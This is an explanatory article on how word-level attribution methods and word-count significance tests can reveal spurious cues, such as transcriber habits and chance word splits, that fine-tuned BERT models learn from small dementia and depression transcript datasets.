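# Using word-level explanations to detect spurious correlations learned by fine-tuned language models in small clinical datasets

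## Spurious cues, fine-tuned models and word-level explanations

Dementia changes how people speak, and researchers often study this change by asking people to describe a picture. The picture is often the "Cookie Theft" scene from the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination, a test for language disorders. It shows a kitchen where a boy steals cookies while a woman dries dishes and the sink overflows. A transcriber writes down what the person says, and a computer program then uses the transcript to estimate the probability that the speaker has dementia.

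Such a program can score well without learning anything about dementia. Suppose one transcriber handled the patients and noted every "um", while another handled the healthy controls and left most of them out. Counting "um" would then separate the two groups, but it would stop working at another clinic. Here "um" is a spurious cue, a feature of the text that predicts the label in one dataset but does not reflect the condition and need not predict it elsewhere. Word-level explanations, which score each word for its contribution to a prediction, are one way to find such cues. But clinical datasets are small, which makes spurious cues more likely and the explanations less certain.

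### How a language model becomes a dementia classifier

A hundred transcripts are too few to teach a program English, so developers start from a pretrained language model, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. They often choose Google's BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018). BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network that represents each piece of a text based on all the other pieces. It was trained on about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, mainly by filling in missing pieces of text. The training procedure picked 15 percent of the pieces at random, hid most of them, and adjusted the network until it predicted the original pieces well.

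A language model reads text as tokens, each of which is a whole word or part of one. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, so a common word such as "boy" is a single token, while a rarer one such as "overflowing" may be split into two or three.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. Devlin and colleagues place a special classification token in front of every text and use the network's final representation of that token as a summary of the whole text. In the smaller version of BERT, this summary consists of 768 numbers. A new classification layer turns it into a score for each label, here dementia and no dementia, and then converts the scores into probabilities. For two labels the new layer needs only about 1,500 weights, but fine-tuning also changes the roughly 110 million parameters of the pretrained model. The program computes a probability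 for a training transcript, compares it with the known diagnosis, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In *To BERT or Not To BERT*, Balagopalan, Eyre and colleagues (2020) went through their training transcripts ten times.

Fine-tuning does not favour symptoms over other patterns in the data. If a transcriber's habit lowers the error as much as a patient's difficulty in finding words, the model can just as easily learn to rely on the habit.

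To check whether a model works on new people, developers keep part of the data out of training and use it as a test set. The standard dataset for the picture task comes from ADReSS, a public competition that Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020) organised and described in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*. It includes 78 people with Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, and 78 without, matched for age and gender. The training set has 108 transcripts and the test set has 48, so each test transcript accounts for about two percentage points of accuracy.

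BERT is small and old by 2026 standards, but it is still used for this task. In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) fine-tuned it on the same 108 transcripts and 105 more from a collection of conversations about health. About 200 examples is very few for adjusting 110 million parameters.

### Why clinical datasets are small

Datasets as small as ADReSS are common in its field. Chandler, Foltz and colleagues (2021) write in *Safeguarding against spurious AI-based predictions* that many psychiatric studies using machine learning have between 10 and 100 participants. DAIC-WOZ, a widely used collection of interviews for detecting depression, has 189 participants.

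Clinical datasets are small partly because each participant has to agree to the recording and its use in research, and an ethics board has to approve the study. Privacy also limits access. A person talking about their health is hard to anonymise, and the more a dataset reveals, the less freely its owners can share it. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) report in *DAIC-WOZ* that the dataset's team removed or disguised names, ages and professions, and released numerical descriptions of faces and gaze instead of the video. Getting access to an existing dataset also takes paperwork. For the health conversations, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde needed ethics reviews at both their own university and the institution that hosts the recordings. Combining datasets repeats these steps for each one and mixes different tasks, interviewers and transcription habits.

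Labels also cost money, because a diagnosis takes a trained clinician. Balagopalan and colleagues describe current ways of diagnosing Alzheimer's disease as slow and expensive. Cheaper labels are available, but they contain some error. DAIC-WOZ, for example, uses the PHQ-8, a short questionnaire that participants fill in about their own symptoms, and counts a score of 10 or more as depression. Burdisso and colleagues caution that answers to such scales shift with a person's emotional state and relationship with the clinician, and that some people exaggerate.

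The number of recordings in a dataset can also overstate how much information it holds. ADReSS draws on an older and larger collection, the Pitt corpus. *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (Sun, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) counts 552 recordings of the picture task in that corpus, but many participants came back for repeat sessions. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the corpus has 208 people with probable or possible Alzheimer's disease and 104 controls. Two recordings of one person share that person's habits of speech, so they carry less information than recordings of two people.

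The ADReSS organisers selected a balanced subset to stop models from telling the groups apart by age or gender. This removes one source of spurious cues but worsens another by shrinking the dataset. Sun and colleagues warn that the smaller selections may make it easier for a model to overfit by learning peculiarities of the sample.

### Three kinds of spurious cue

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable affects the other and the link comes from chance or from a third variable that affects both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how machine-learning researchers use the word and found that few apply this causal test. Most instead consider whether the feature is relevant to the task, whether the link holds in new data, whether a person would use the feature, or whether relying on it could do harm. These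 standards can conflict. Bell and Wang give the example of night-time brightness, which does not affect the tide but can help predict it because the moon affects both, even though the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense.

For a classifier of patients' language, a cue's relevance and its validity in new data matter most. These two criteria help separate three types of cue that need different remedies.

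The simplest kind of spurious cue is a chance association. If fifty-four patients and fifty-four controls describe the same picture, their descriptions will contain hundreds of different words, and a few of those words will appear mostly in one group by chance. For example, six patients and no controls might mention the curtains. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that many rules fit a small dataset equally well, and that a learning algorithm tends to learn a simple one. Treating any mention of curtains as a sign of dementia would be such a rule. A test set gives some protection because the coincidence should not recur among new people, but with only 48 people in the test set, it sometimes will.

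Some spurious cues come from how a dataset was collected or transcribed. The transcripts in ADReSS follow a convention called CHAT, in which the transcriber adds codes for filled pauses, false starts, and remarks that later analysis should leave out. *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) treats several of these codes as tokens, alongside words such as "sink" and "faucet". The codes are ambiguous as cues. A code for a false start records something the patient did, which may well be a sign of the illness, but it also records a decision by the transcriber. If the transcriber was stricter for one group than for the other, part of the code's predictive value comes from the transcription rather than the patient's speech.

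Automatic transcription also introduces artefacts. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an automatic transcript of a depression interview in which the interviewer interrupts with "Thanks for watching!" Almost certainly nobody said this; speech-recognition software can fill noisy or silent stretches with stock phrases. If one group's recordings were noisier, a classifier could use such phrases as a cue. Liu and colleagues gave a classifier only the silences from the original Pitt recordings and found that background noise differs between patients and controls. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) suspect similar problems in other clinical speech collections. Both studies concern sound, which word-level explanations cannot inspect, but the same differences in recording conditions can also affect transcripts.

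The usual test set does not reveal that a model relies on an artefact. The same people, equipment and software produced the training and test transcripts, so the cue works equally well on both, and the accuracy figure looks sound until someone tries the model on data from elsewhere.

The remaining kind of cue is a real association that is not a symptom of the patient. In DAIC-WOZ, the interviewer asks some participants whether they still go to therapy, usually after they have disclosed an earlier diagnosis. The question predicts depression because people with a past diagnosis are more likely to be depressed now. This link does not come from sampling or transcription errors, and it will recur with any interviewer who follows up on disclosures.

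Researchers disagree about whether a model's reliance on the interviewer's questions should count as spurious. Burdisso and colleagues cite several groups who include the interviewer's turns in training and argue that the questions supply context and help a model find the informative parts of the answers. This argument has some merit. A clinician also interprets a patient's answers in light of the questions and the patient's history, and a cue that holds wherever interviews are conducted the same way will remain predictive in new data from those interviews.

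The case against using the follow-up question as a cue is that a model that recognises it has recovered a diagnosis somebody else already made and has learned nothing about how depressed people talk. Such a model will be least helpful for people who have never been diagnosed, who are the people a screening tool is for. The cue can therefore be useful for prediction but invalid as evidence about the patient's language. Which of these matters depends on what the developers claim. They may still be able to claim that the system predicts questionnaire scores in interviews of this format, but this evidence does not support a claim that depression shows in the patient's choice of words.

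Patients can also disclose the same fact with phrases such as "my therapist" or "when they diagnosed me". Deleting the interviewer's turns leaves these phrases in place.

### A score for every word

A word-level explanation takes one transcript and one prediction and gives each word of the transcript an attribution score, a number for that word's contribution to the prediction. Here is an invented example, for a model that puts the probability of dementia high after reading "okay the boy wants that thing":

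| okay | the | boy | wants | that | thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.31 | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.22 |

Words with positive scores pushed the prediction towards dementia, and words with negative scores pushed it away. By these scores, the model relied mainly on "okay" and "thing", while "boy" counted slightly against dementia.

An attribution score is not a probability, and Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn against treating it as the size of a clinical effect. A score of +0.22 for "thing" does not mean that people who say the word are 22 percent more likely to be ill. The score applies to one occurrence of the word in one transcript, and "thing" may score near or below zero in other contexts. For the same reason, we can learn little about the model in general from one explanation. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) compares generalizing in this way to judging a classifier's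 accuracy from a single correct answer.

Another question is how faithful the scores are, meaning how far they reflect what the model uses. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. In the example, the score for "thing" is plausible because someone with dementia may lose the word "cookies" and reach for a vaguer one, while the score for "okay" is implausible. These impressions do not show whether either score is faithful. The model may have ignored "thing" altogether, and the scoring method may have assigned it importance by mistake.

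Plausible explanations can mislead a search for spurious cues. A clinician who sees "thing" at the top of the list will be inclined to trust the model, but if the score is unfaithful, the clinician won't see what the model really used. An odd-looking list may lead people to blame the explanation method, even though a faithful explanation of a bad model should look odd. If the model relies on "okay", the analyst needs to see a high score for "okay".

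### Two judgments about each word

Anyone reading such a list has to judge both whether the model uses the word and whether the word is clinically meaningful. Experiments on the model can help answer the first question, but they cannot settle the second, which is about the illness. A word is a spurious cue in use only if the model relies on it and it does not reflect the condition, so a mistake in either judgment can lead to the wrong conclusion about the word.

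The clinical judgment is hard because recognised signs of dementia in speech are seldom single words. Balagopalan and colleagues took several features from earlier research, including the proportion of pronouns, the richness of the vocabulary, and how many of the things in the picture the speaker mentions. A description with far more pronouns than nouns might be a symptom, even though no single "she" is. If a patient fails to mention the overflowing sink, the transcript has no word to score. Fillers are even harder to interpret, because "uh" can reflect trouble finding a word, a lifelong habit, or a transcriber who writes down every sound.

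A small sample makes it harder to judge which words the model relies on and whether those words are related to the illness. Fine-tuning the model again or replacing a few patients may change the word scores. A word that only a few people said offers little evidence about the illness, even if its score is high.

To check for spurious cues, the analyst first counts which words separate the groups, before looking at any model. The analyst then computes attribution scores for the fine-tuned model and tests whether its predictions respond to the high-scoring words as the scores imply. The next steps are to combine the scores over patients, judge the words that stand out, and repeat the analysis with new training runs and different patients. If a cue still looks suspicious, it needs to be confirmed with evidence independent of the explanation, by withholding part of the text or using data from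 another source. It makes sense to correct the model and report the findings only after this confirmation.

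## Listing the words that separate the groups by chance

For each word in the training transcripts, the analyst counts how many patients and how many controls use it at least once. The count should cover everything the model will read, including fillers, punctuation, transcription codes and any turns by the interviewer. A word that eight patients and no controls use may be a spurious cue, whereas one that 20 patients and 19 controls use can't separate the groups by itself.

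It helps to list these words before computing any explanation, because it is hard to judge a word's counts impartially after seeing that it has a high attribution score.

### How many words split the groups by luck

The ADReSS training set has 54 people with Alzheimer's disease and 54 controls, with one recording each, according to *Dementia classification from spontaneous speech using wrapper-based feature selection* (2025). Suppose eight of these 108 people use a word that has nothing to do with dementia. The chance that the first of them is a patient is 54 in 108. That leaves 53 patients among 107 people, so the chance that the second is also a patient is 53 in 107, and so on. The chance that all eight are patients is

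54/108 × 53/107 × 52/106 × … × 47/101 ≈ 0.003.

All eight could just as easily be controls, which doubles the chance to about 0.6 percent. That is small for one word, but among 1,000 such words we should expect about six to split the groups perfectly by luck. Another 54 or so would split seven to one. The rarer the word, the worse the problem:

| People who use the word | Chance that all are in one group | Expected perfect splits among 1,000 such words |
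|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 243 |
| 5 | 5.7% | 57 |
| 8 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 14 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

Most words in ordinary speech are rare, so a small dataset will always contain some that separate the groups by chance. These words also tend to occur together, because someone who mentions the curtains will probably mention the window too. Together they can cover much of the dataset. For example, six words used by eight speakers each could appear in up to 48 of the 108 transcripts.

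*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a link between a word and a label can reduce a model's accuracy. Amazon reviews were selected so that every review with "book" was positive and every review with "movie" was negative. A fine-tuned model was 95.7 percent accurate on test reviews selected in the same way, but only 53.3 percent accurate on reviews where these words did not predict the label.

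### A test for a single word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test that considers both how unevenly a word is distributed and how many texts contain it:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of texts that contain the word, and p̂ is the share of those texts with a given label, such as dementia. The base rate p₀ is the share we would expect if the word were unrelated to the label. The denominator is the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between p̂ and p₀.

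With two equal groups, p₀ is 0.5. For a word that eight patients and no controls use, p̂ is 1, the standard error is 0.177, and z is 0.5/0.177, or 2.83. Chance alone produces a z beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5 percent of the time. When the groups are unequal, p₀ is the base rate of patients in the sample. In DAIC-WOZ, 56 of the 189 participants count as depressed, so a word does not help separate the groups if 30 percent of its users are depressed.

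Gardner and colleagues note that the formula relies on an approximation that needs a large n. For the word with eight users, it gives a p-value of 0.0047, where the p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the word is unrelated to the label. The direct calculation above, known as Fisher's exact test, gives 0.0059 and is the better choice for small clinical datasets.

A significant result only makes a word a candidate, and deciding whether it is spurious takes clinical judgment. In diagnosis, frequent use of a vague word such as "thing" may itself be a symptom. Diagnosis therefore differs from the tasks that Gardner and colleagues discuss, which require understanding language. They argue that in those tasks every link between a single word and a label is spurious, because meaning depends on how words combine. For example, a competent reader would not call a review positive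 just because it contains "amazing".

More data would remove chance associations but not those that come from how the data were collected. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model in which the person assembling the dataset rejects a fraction r of the texts that contain a certain word and have one of two labels. Of the remaining texts with that word, a share of 1/(2 − r) have the other label. If a clinic discarded half of the control transcripts that contain "um", two thirds of the remaining transcripts with "um" would come from patients, however many people took part. A larger sample would only make this link easier to detect.

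### Correcting for a thousand tests

If the analyst tests 1,000 words unrelated to the label and flags every p-value below 0.05, up to about 50 will be false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of one or more false alarms below 5 percent. Gardner and colleagues applied it to 28,000 words in SNLI, a collection of more than half a million sentence pairs, and still found very many words linked to a label.

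With 108 people, almost no words pass the correction. The threshold for 1,000 words is 0.00005, and the p-value of the word with eight users is more than a hundred times that. A word would need at least 14 users to pass, even if all of them were in the same group. Suppose a transcriber's habits put "um" into the transcripts of 14 patients and only three controls. This cue could help a model, but its p-value is 0.007, so it would fail the correction. If two thirds of the transcripts with "um" came from patients, as in the clinic above, about 150 transcripts would have to contain it before the link passed, which is more than the 108 in the whole training set.

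One less strict method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words. Another is to shuffle the diagnoses among the 108 people many times and count how many words split the groups as unevenly as in the real data. Shuffling keeps each person's words together, so it accounts for words that tend to occur together. If the real data contain nine perfect splits and the shuffled data contain six on average, most of the nine are probably luck, although we can't tell which.

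Missing a real cue from this list is worse than including a harmless word, because later steps can rule out the harmless word. It therefore makes sense to rank words by their uncorrected p-values and keep more of them than a correction for multiple comparisons would allow. A claim that patients in general use a word more often than controls should still pass the corrected threshold.

### Counting people instead of occurrences

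The arithmetic so far assumes that eight uses of a word come from eight different people. Gardner and colleagues counted every appearance separately, even within one text. This matters little for single sentences, but one person may say "um" forty times in a clinical interview.

Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, show that such counts can mislead. In a collection of British fiction, the name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in texts by men and 169 times in texts by women. A standard test that treats each occurrence as independent gives a p-value below 0.0001. But only 5 of the 409 texts contain the name. One text accounts for all 408 occurrences by men, and the other four are by women, so counting texts instead of occurrences reverses the direction of the difference. Three tests that compare texts give p-values between 0.19 and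 0.78.

Cutting interviews into segments causes the same problem. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) divided the speech of the DAIC-WOZ participants into 6,545 segments. A model trained on some segments from the test speakers classified those speakers' other segments with 97.65 percent accuracy. When the same amount of training data came only from other people, accuracy fell to 58.74 percent. The first model had learned to recognise the speakers, and could pick the right one out of 38 about 91 percent of the time. This study used audio, and a voice is easy to recognise, but a transcript can also identify someone through a job, a town or a favourite phrase.

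*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* explains the effect with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If each person has ten records and the test holds out one at a time, a program can recognise the person from the other nine and always get the diagnosis right. If the test holds out all of a person's records, accuracy drops to about 50 percent.

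Each person should therefore count once in the word list, and all their records should be in the same set, either training or test. Chandler and colleagues did this for 104 participants who completed 344 sessions of memory and language tasks. Luz and colleagues designed ADReSS to avoid repeated recordings of the same person.

### What a test set of 48 people can settle

The word list is still useful when the model does well on new people, because a small test set gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose the model classifies 40 of the 48 people in the ADReSS test set correctly, which is 83 percent. The 95 percent interval, a range of true accuracies that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 70 to 91 percent, so the model might be mediocre or very good.

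The test set is also too small to show whether one cue matters. Suppose the analyst deletes "um" from every transcript, fine-tunes a new model, and finds that it gets 36 people right instead of 40. If four predictions changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, a split this one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight, even without allowing for variation between training runs. If the new model still gets 40 right, the original model may still have relied on "um", because the new one may have found another cue to replace it.

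*Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models* (2025) found that results from models that detect depression from speech varied too much when test sets had fewer than about 1,000 data points. Results stabilised with about 2,000 training samples, but almost all earlier studies had used only a few hundred. Models that used words did better overall, but those that used sound handled small samples better.

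*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) describes a negative association between sample size and reported accuracy in research on brain disorders, Alzheimer's speech and autism. More data should not make a properly trained model worse. Small studies probably report higher accuracy because they overfit more, their results vary more, and researchers are more likely to publish good results.

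A well-known study of psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality, had only five cases. In *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015) interviewed 34 young people at high risk and followed them for up to two and a half years. They measured the lowest coherence between neighbouring phrases, the longest phrase, and the rate of words such as "which" in the transcripts, and reported that these three measures predicted who became ill with 100 percent accuracy. Predicting that everyone would stay well would have been 85 percent accurate, because 29 of the 34 did.

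Sellier Silva, Ahrens and colleagues (2025) criticise this result in *Speech and Language Markers as Longitudinal Predictors of Youth Mental Health*. They point out that the study had only five cases for three measures, or 1.67 cases per measure, which makes overfitting likely. They also write that the classifier was tested on its own training data without cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold out some participants and test on them. However, Bedi and colleagues describe cross-validating by leaving out one participant at a time.

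But their reported accuracy doesn't fit that description. The classifier draws the smallest convex shape around the participants who stayed well, with one dimension for each measure, and predicts psychosis for anyone outside it. Each corner is a participant. If we leave that participant out, they fall outside the redrawn shape, and the classifier wrongly predicts psychosis. A solid shape in three dimensions has at least four corners, so leaving out each participant in turn should produce at least four errors, for an accuracy of at most 88 percent. The 100 percent figure probably comes from a shape drawn around all 29 people who stayed well, which supports the reviewers' criticism.

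Even taken at face value, detecting five out of five cases is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 48 percent. Bedi and colleagues warned that their estimate might be too high and called for a larger study. A later study with 93 at-risk participants reached 79 percent accuracy, according to *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing*.

### What the count cannot show

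A word count describes the dataset, so it can't show whether a model uses a word. Gardner and colleagues checked whether fine-tuned models use the words linked to each label by giving them single words as input and comparing the most strongly linked words with the least linked. On SNLI, the strongly linked words raised the predicted probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the weakly linked words did. On RTE, a similar task with about a hundredth of the data, the difference was only 2 points. They think the smaller amount of data explains this, so a model fine-tuned on a small clinical dataset may well not use many of the words on the list. Single words are also unnatural inputs, and a model may treat the same words differently in a full transcript.

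The count also misses cues that involve more than one word. Suppose half of each group says "sink" and half says "water", but each control says both words or neither, while each patient says exactly one. Neither word would look suspicious alone, but together they would separate the groups perfectly. The count also ignores word order. *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density* shuffled the words in its transcripts, which leaves every word count unchanged, and found that its measure of meaning depended on how people arranged words into sentences.

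Transcript length is another possible cue. *Cross-linguistic benchmarking of NLP metrics for psychosis research* (Stein, Bobrovskiy and colleagues, 2026) compared 51 language measures in German and Russian speakers. Simple measures of how much people said did better than most of the others, and in the Russian data no measure tracked symptom severity better than word count. Speaking less can be a symptom, but a transcript can also be short because the interviewer moved on early. Length also distorts the word list. People who talk longer use more distinct words, so if the controls talk more, most words will be associated with the controls.

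### The list of suspects

The result of this step is a table. Here is an invented example for the 108 training transcripts, with p-values from Fisher's exact test:

| Word | Patients (of 54) | Controls (of 54) | p-value | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thing | 8 | 0 | 0.006 | trouble finding words, or chance |
| um | 14 | 3 | 0.007 | hesitation, or a transcriber's habit |
| curtains | 6 | 0 | 0.03 | chance |
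| okay | 11 | 3 | 0.04 | replies to an interviewer's prompts, or chance |

The analyst then adds anything that could be a cue because of how the data were collected, even if its p-value is high. Examples are transcription codes, the interviewer's questions, mentions of treatment, and transcript length. It also helps to list some words that both groups use about equally often. If these words later get attribution scores as high as the suspects do, a high score for a suspect such as "um" is weak evidence that the model relies on it.

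## Computing a score for each word

The suspect words are ones that a model could use to separate the groups. Attribution scores give a first indication of which ones the fine-tuned model uses. Some scoring methods remove words from the text and run the model again, while others trace a prediction backwards through the network. The choice of method matters most when several words provide the same cue, which happens often in small datasets.

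In the formulas below, f(text) is the model's output for a text. For now, this output is the probability of dementia.

### Leaving out one word at a time

The simplest method deletes a word, runs the model again and takes the difference:

score(word) = f(text) − f(text without the word)

If the probability of dementia is 0.90 for the full text and 0.59 without "okay", then "okay" gets a score of +0.31. Scoring every word in a 150-word transcript takes 151 runs, which requires little compute for a model as small as BERT.

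*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) uses a variant that averages the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label over all test texts that contain the word. A negative score means the model does better without the word. One example in the paper is "bonehead" in a film review that praises "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". In a dementia dataset, a word like this could be a spurious cue that pushes the model towards the wrong label, such as "um" in the transcript of a hesitant but healthy speaker.

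Leaving out one word at a time fails when another word carries the same information. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 to a transcript with neither "curtains" nor "window", and 0.8 to a transcript with either word or both. If a patient says both, deleting either one alone leaves the probability at 0.8. Both words therefore get a score of zero, even though together they raised the probability by 0.3. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, make the same point with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value does not change the result, so this method would wrongly assign no importance to either.

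Repeated words cause the same problem. If a patient says "um" forty times, deleting one will hardly change the prediction, so it is better to delete all forty.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It works as follows:

1. Make thousands of copies of the text, and remove a random selection of words from each.
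2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear formula g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where zᵢ is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 if it does not. The best weights w minimise the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies.

The weights w are the attribution scores. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a limited number of words before the final fit. It treats a text as a set of distinct words, so all uses of "um" in a text share one score.

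Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. The explanations gave high scores to "Posting", a message-header word unrelated to either topic. It appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. Without the headers, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters.

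In the two-word example, LIME's result depends on the weights. If all four combinations of the two words have equal weight, each word gets a score of 0.15. If the original has weight 1, the copies that lack one word have weight 0.5, and the copy that lacks both has weight 0.1, each word's score drops to 0.06. The score drops because the shared cue shows up only in the copy that lacks both words, and that copy has little weight.

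### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a text, we add the words one by one in some order and record how much each word changes the model's output. A word's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

Two words can be added in only two orders. If "curtains" comes first, it raises the probability by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, and "window" then adds nothing. In the other order, "window" adds the 0.3 and "curtains" adds nothing. Each word's average contribution is therefore 0.15.

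For a text of M words, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with word i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of words that does not include word i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output for an empty one. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of word scores, only Shapley values combine this property with two others. The other two are that absent words score zero and that a word's score never falls when the model changes in a way that makes the word contribute more.

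The exact calculation needs the model's output for every possible set of words. For 150 words, this means about 10⁴⁵ runs, so in practice everyone approximates. One way is to sample random orders. Another is Kernel SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, which follows LIME's procedure but uses a different weight for a copy that keeps k of the M words:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

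Here C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. With these weights, the linear fit gives the Shapley values. In a text of ten words, a copy that keeps one or nine words gets 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. Nearly empty copies are informative because they show the effect of a word on its own.

A third approximation, the partition explainer in the SHAP software, removes whole groups of tokens and divides each group's credit among its members. Zhou, Saha and colleagues needed only 86 runs for a text of 512 tokens with this method (*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, 2026).

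### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The smaller version of BERT represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. The gradient measures how fast the output changes with each of these numbers. The software that trains the model already computes gradients, so a single forward and backward pass through the network provides the scores for all words.

We can reduce a token's gradient to one score by taking its length, for instance the sum of the absolute values of its 768 components. This score is never negative, so it shows how sensitive the output is to the token but not whether the token pushes the prediction toward or away from dementia. Gradient times input multiplies each component of the gradient by the matching component of the token's vector and adds up the products, which gives a score that can be positive or negative.

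Both methods measure only the effect of tiny changes around the actual text, so they can miss words that matter. In the two-word example, let x₁ and x₂ run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present), and let the output be 0.5 + 0.3 × min(1, x₁ + x₂). When both words are present, a small change in either has no effect, so both gradients are zero, even though removing both words would lower the output from 0.8 to 0.5. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes this failure for networks whose output has levelled off.

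They propose Integrated Gradients as a solution. The method starts from a baseline input x′, which represents the absence of information, and moves to the real input x in a straight line, measuring the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient along the path from α = 0 to α = 1. In the example, the gradient for each word is 0.3 on the first half of the path and zero on the second half, so each word gets 0.15.

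These scores should also add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline, which is a way to check the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the path usually bring the sum within 5 percent of that difference, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps. They also found that a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for had learned a spurious correlation between the word "charles" and yes/no questions.

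Integrated Gradients can find such cues in clinical text too. *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models* (2024) applied it to models that choose a brain-scan protocol from a doctor's order. "Rule" and "date" were among the most important words for choosing the brain tumour protocol, and the study attributes this to bias.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

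Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖwₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ

Here R is a unit's relevance, or share of the score, z is its activation, and w is the strength of a connection. If a unit with a relevance of 0.8 received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 0.6 back to the first and 0.2 to the second. The total relevance stays the same all the way back to the tokens, apart from small losses to constant terms in the network.

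Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that gradient times input does not preserve the total in a transformer. One reason is layer normalisation, which rescales a set of numbers to a standard spread. Multiplying all the numbers by a constant therefore leaves the result unchanged. The sum of gradient times input measures the response to that kind of change, so it is almost zero. The other reason is attention, which mixes information between tokens using weights that depend on the tokens. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants while they compute the explanation. Their version of LRP then becomes an ordinary gradient-times-input calculation and needs no more computation.

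A newer variant, AttnLRP, also passes relevance through the attention weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested scoring methods on sentences where a model had to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. It measured how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scored tokens. In the smaller BERT model, this happened in 77.5 percent of sentences for both AttnLRP and gradient length, compared with 29 percent for gradient times input and 8 percent for random scores. In a small Llama 3 model, AttnLRP reached 88 percent, but gradient length fell to 28 percent, close to the 24 percent expected by chance. A method that works well on BERT may therefore work poorly on another type of model.

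LRP has a theoretical drawback. Sundararajan and colleagues show that it can assign different scores in two networks whose outputs match for every input, because the scores depend on how each network is built.

Attention weights are a weaker choice for word scores, although the model already computes them. A high weight shows that the model drew on information from a token at one point in the network, but not which label the token supported or whether the information affected the prediction. The weights also don't measure information that travels through other parts of the network.

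### Words from the same few patients

The table below shows the scores each method gives two words, first when either word is enough to raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and then when both are needed. The LIME scores use the unequal weights above, and the gradient scores assume that the output changes linearly until it levels off.

| Method | Model runs for 150 words | Either word is enough | Both are needed |
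|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out one word | 151 | 0 | 0.30 |
| LIME | about 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Shapley values | 10⁴⁵ exactly, far fewer with SHAP | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gradient times input | 1, with a backward pass | 0 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20–300, with backward passes | 0.15 | 0.15 |
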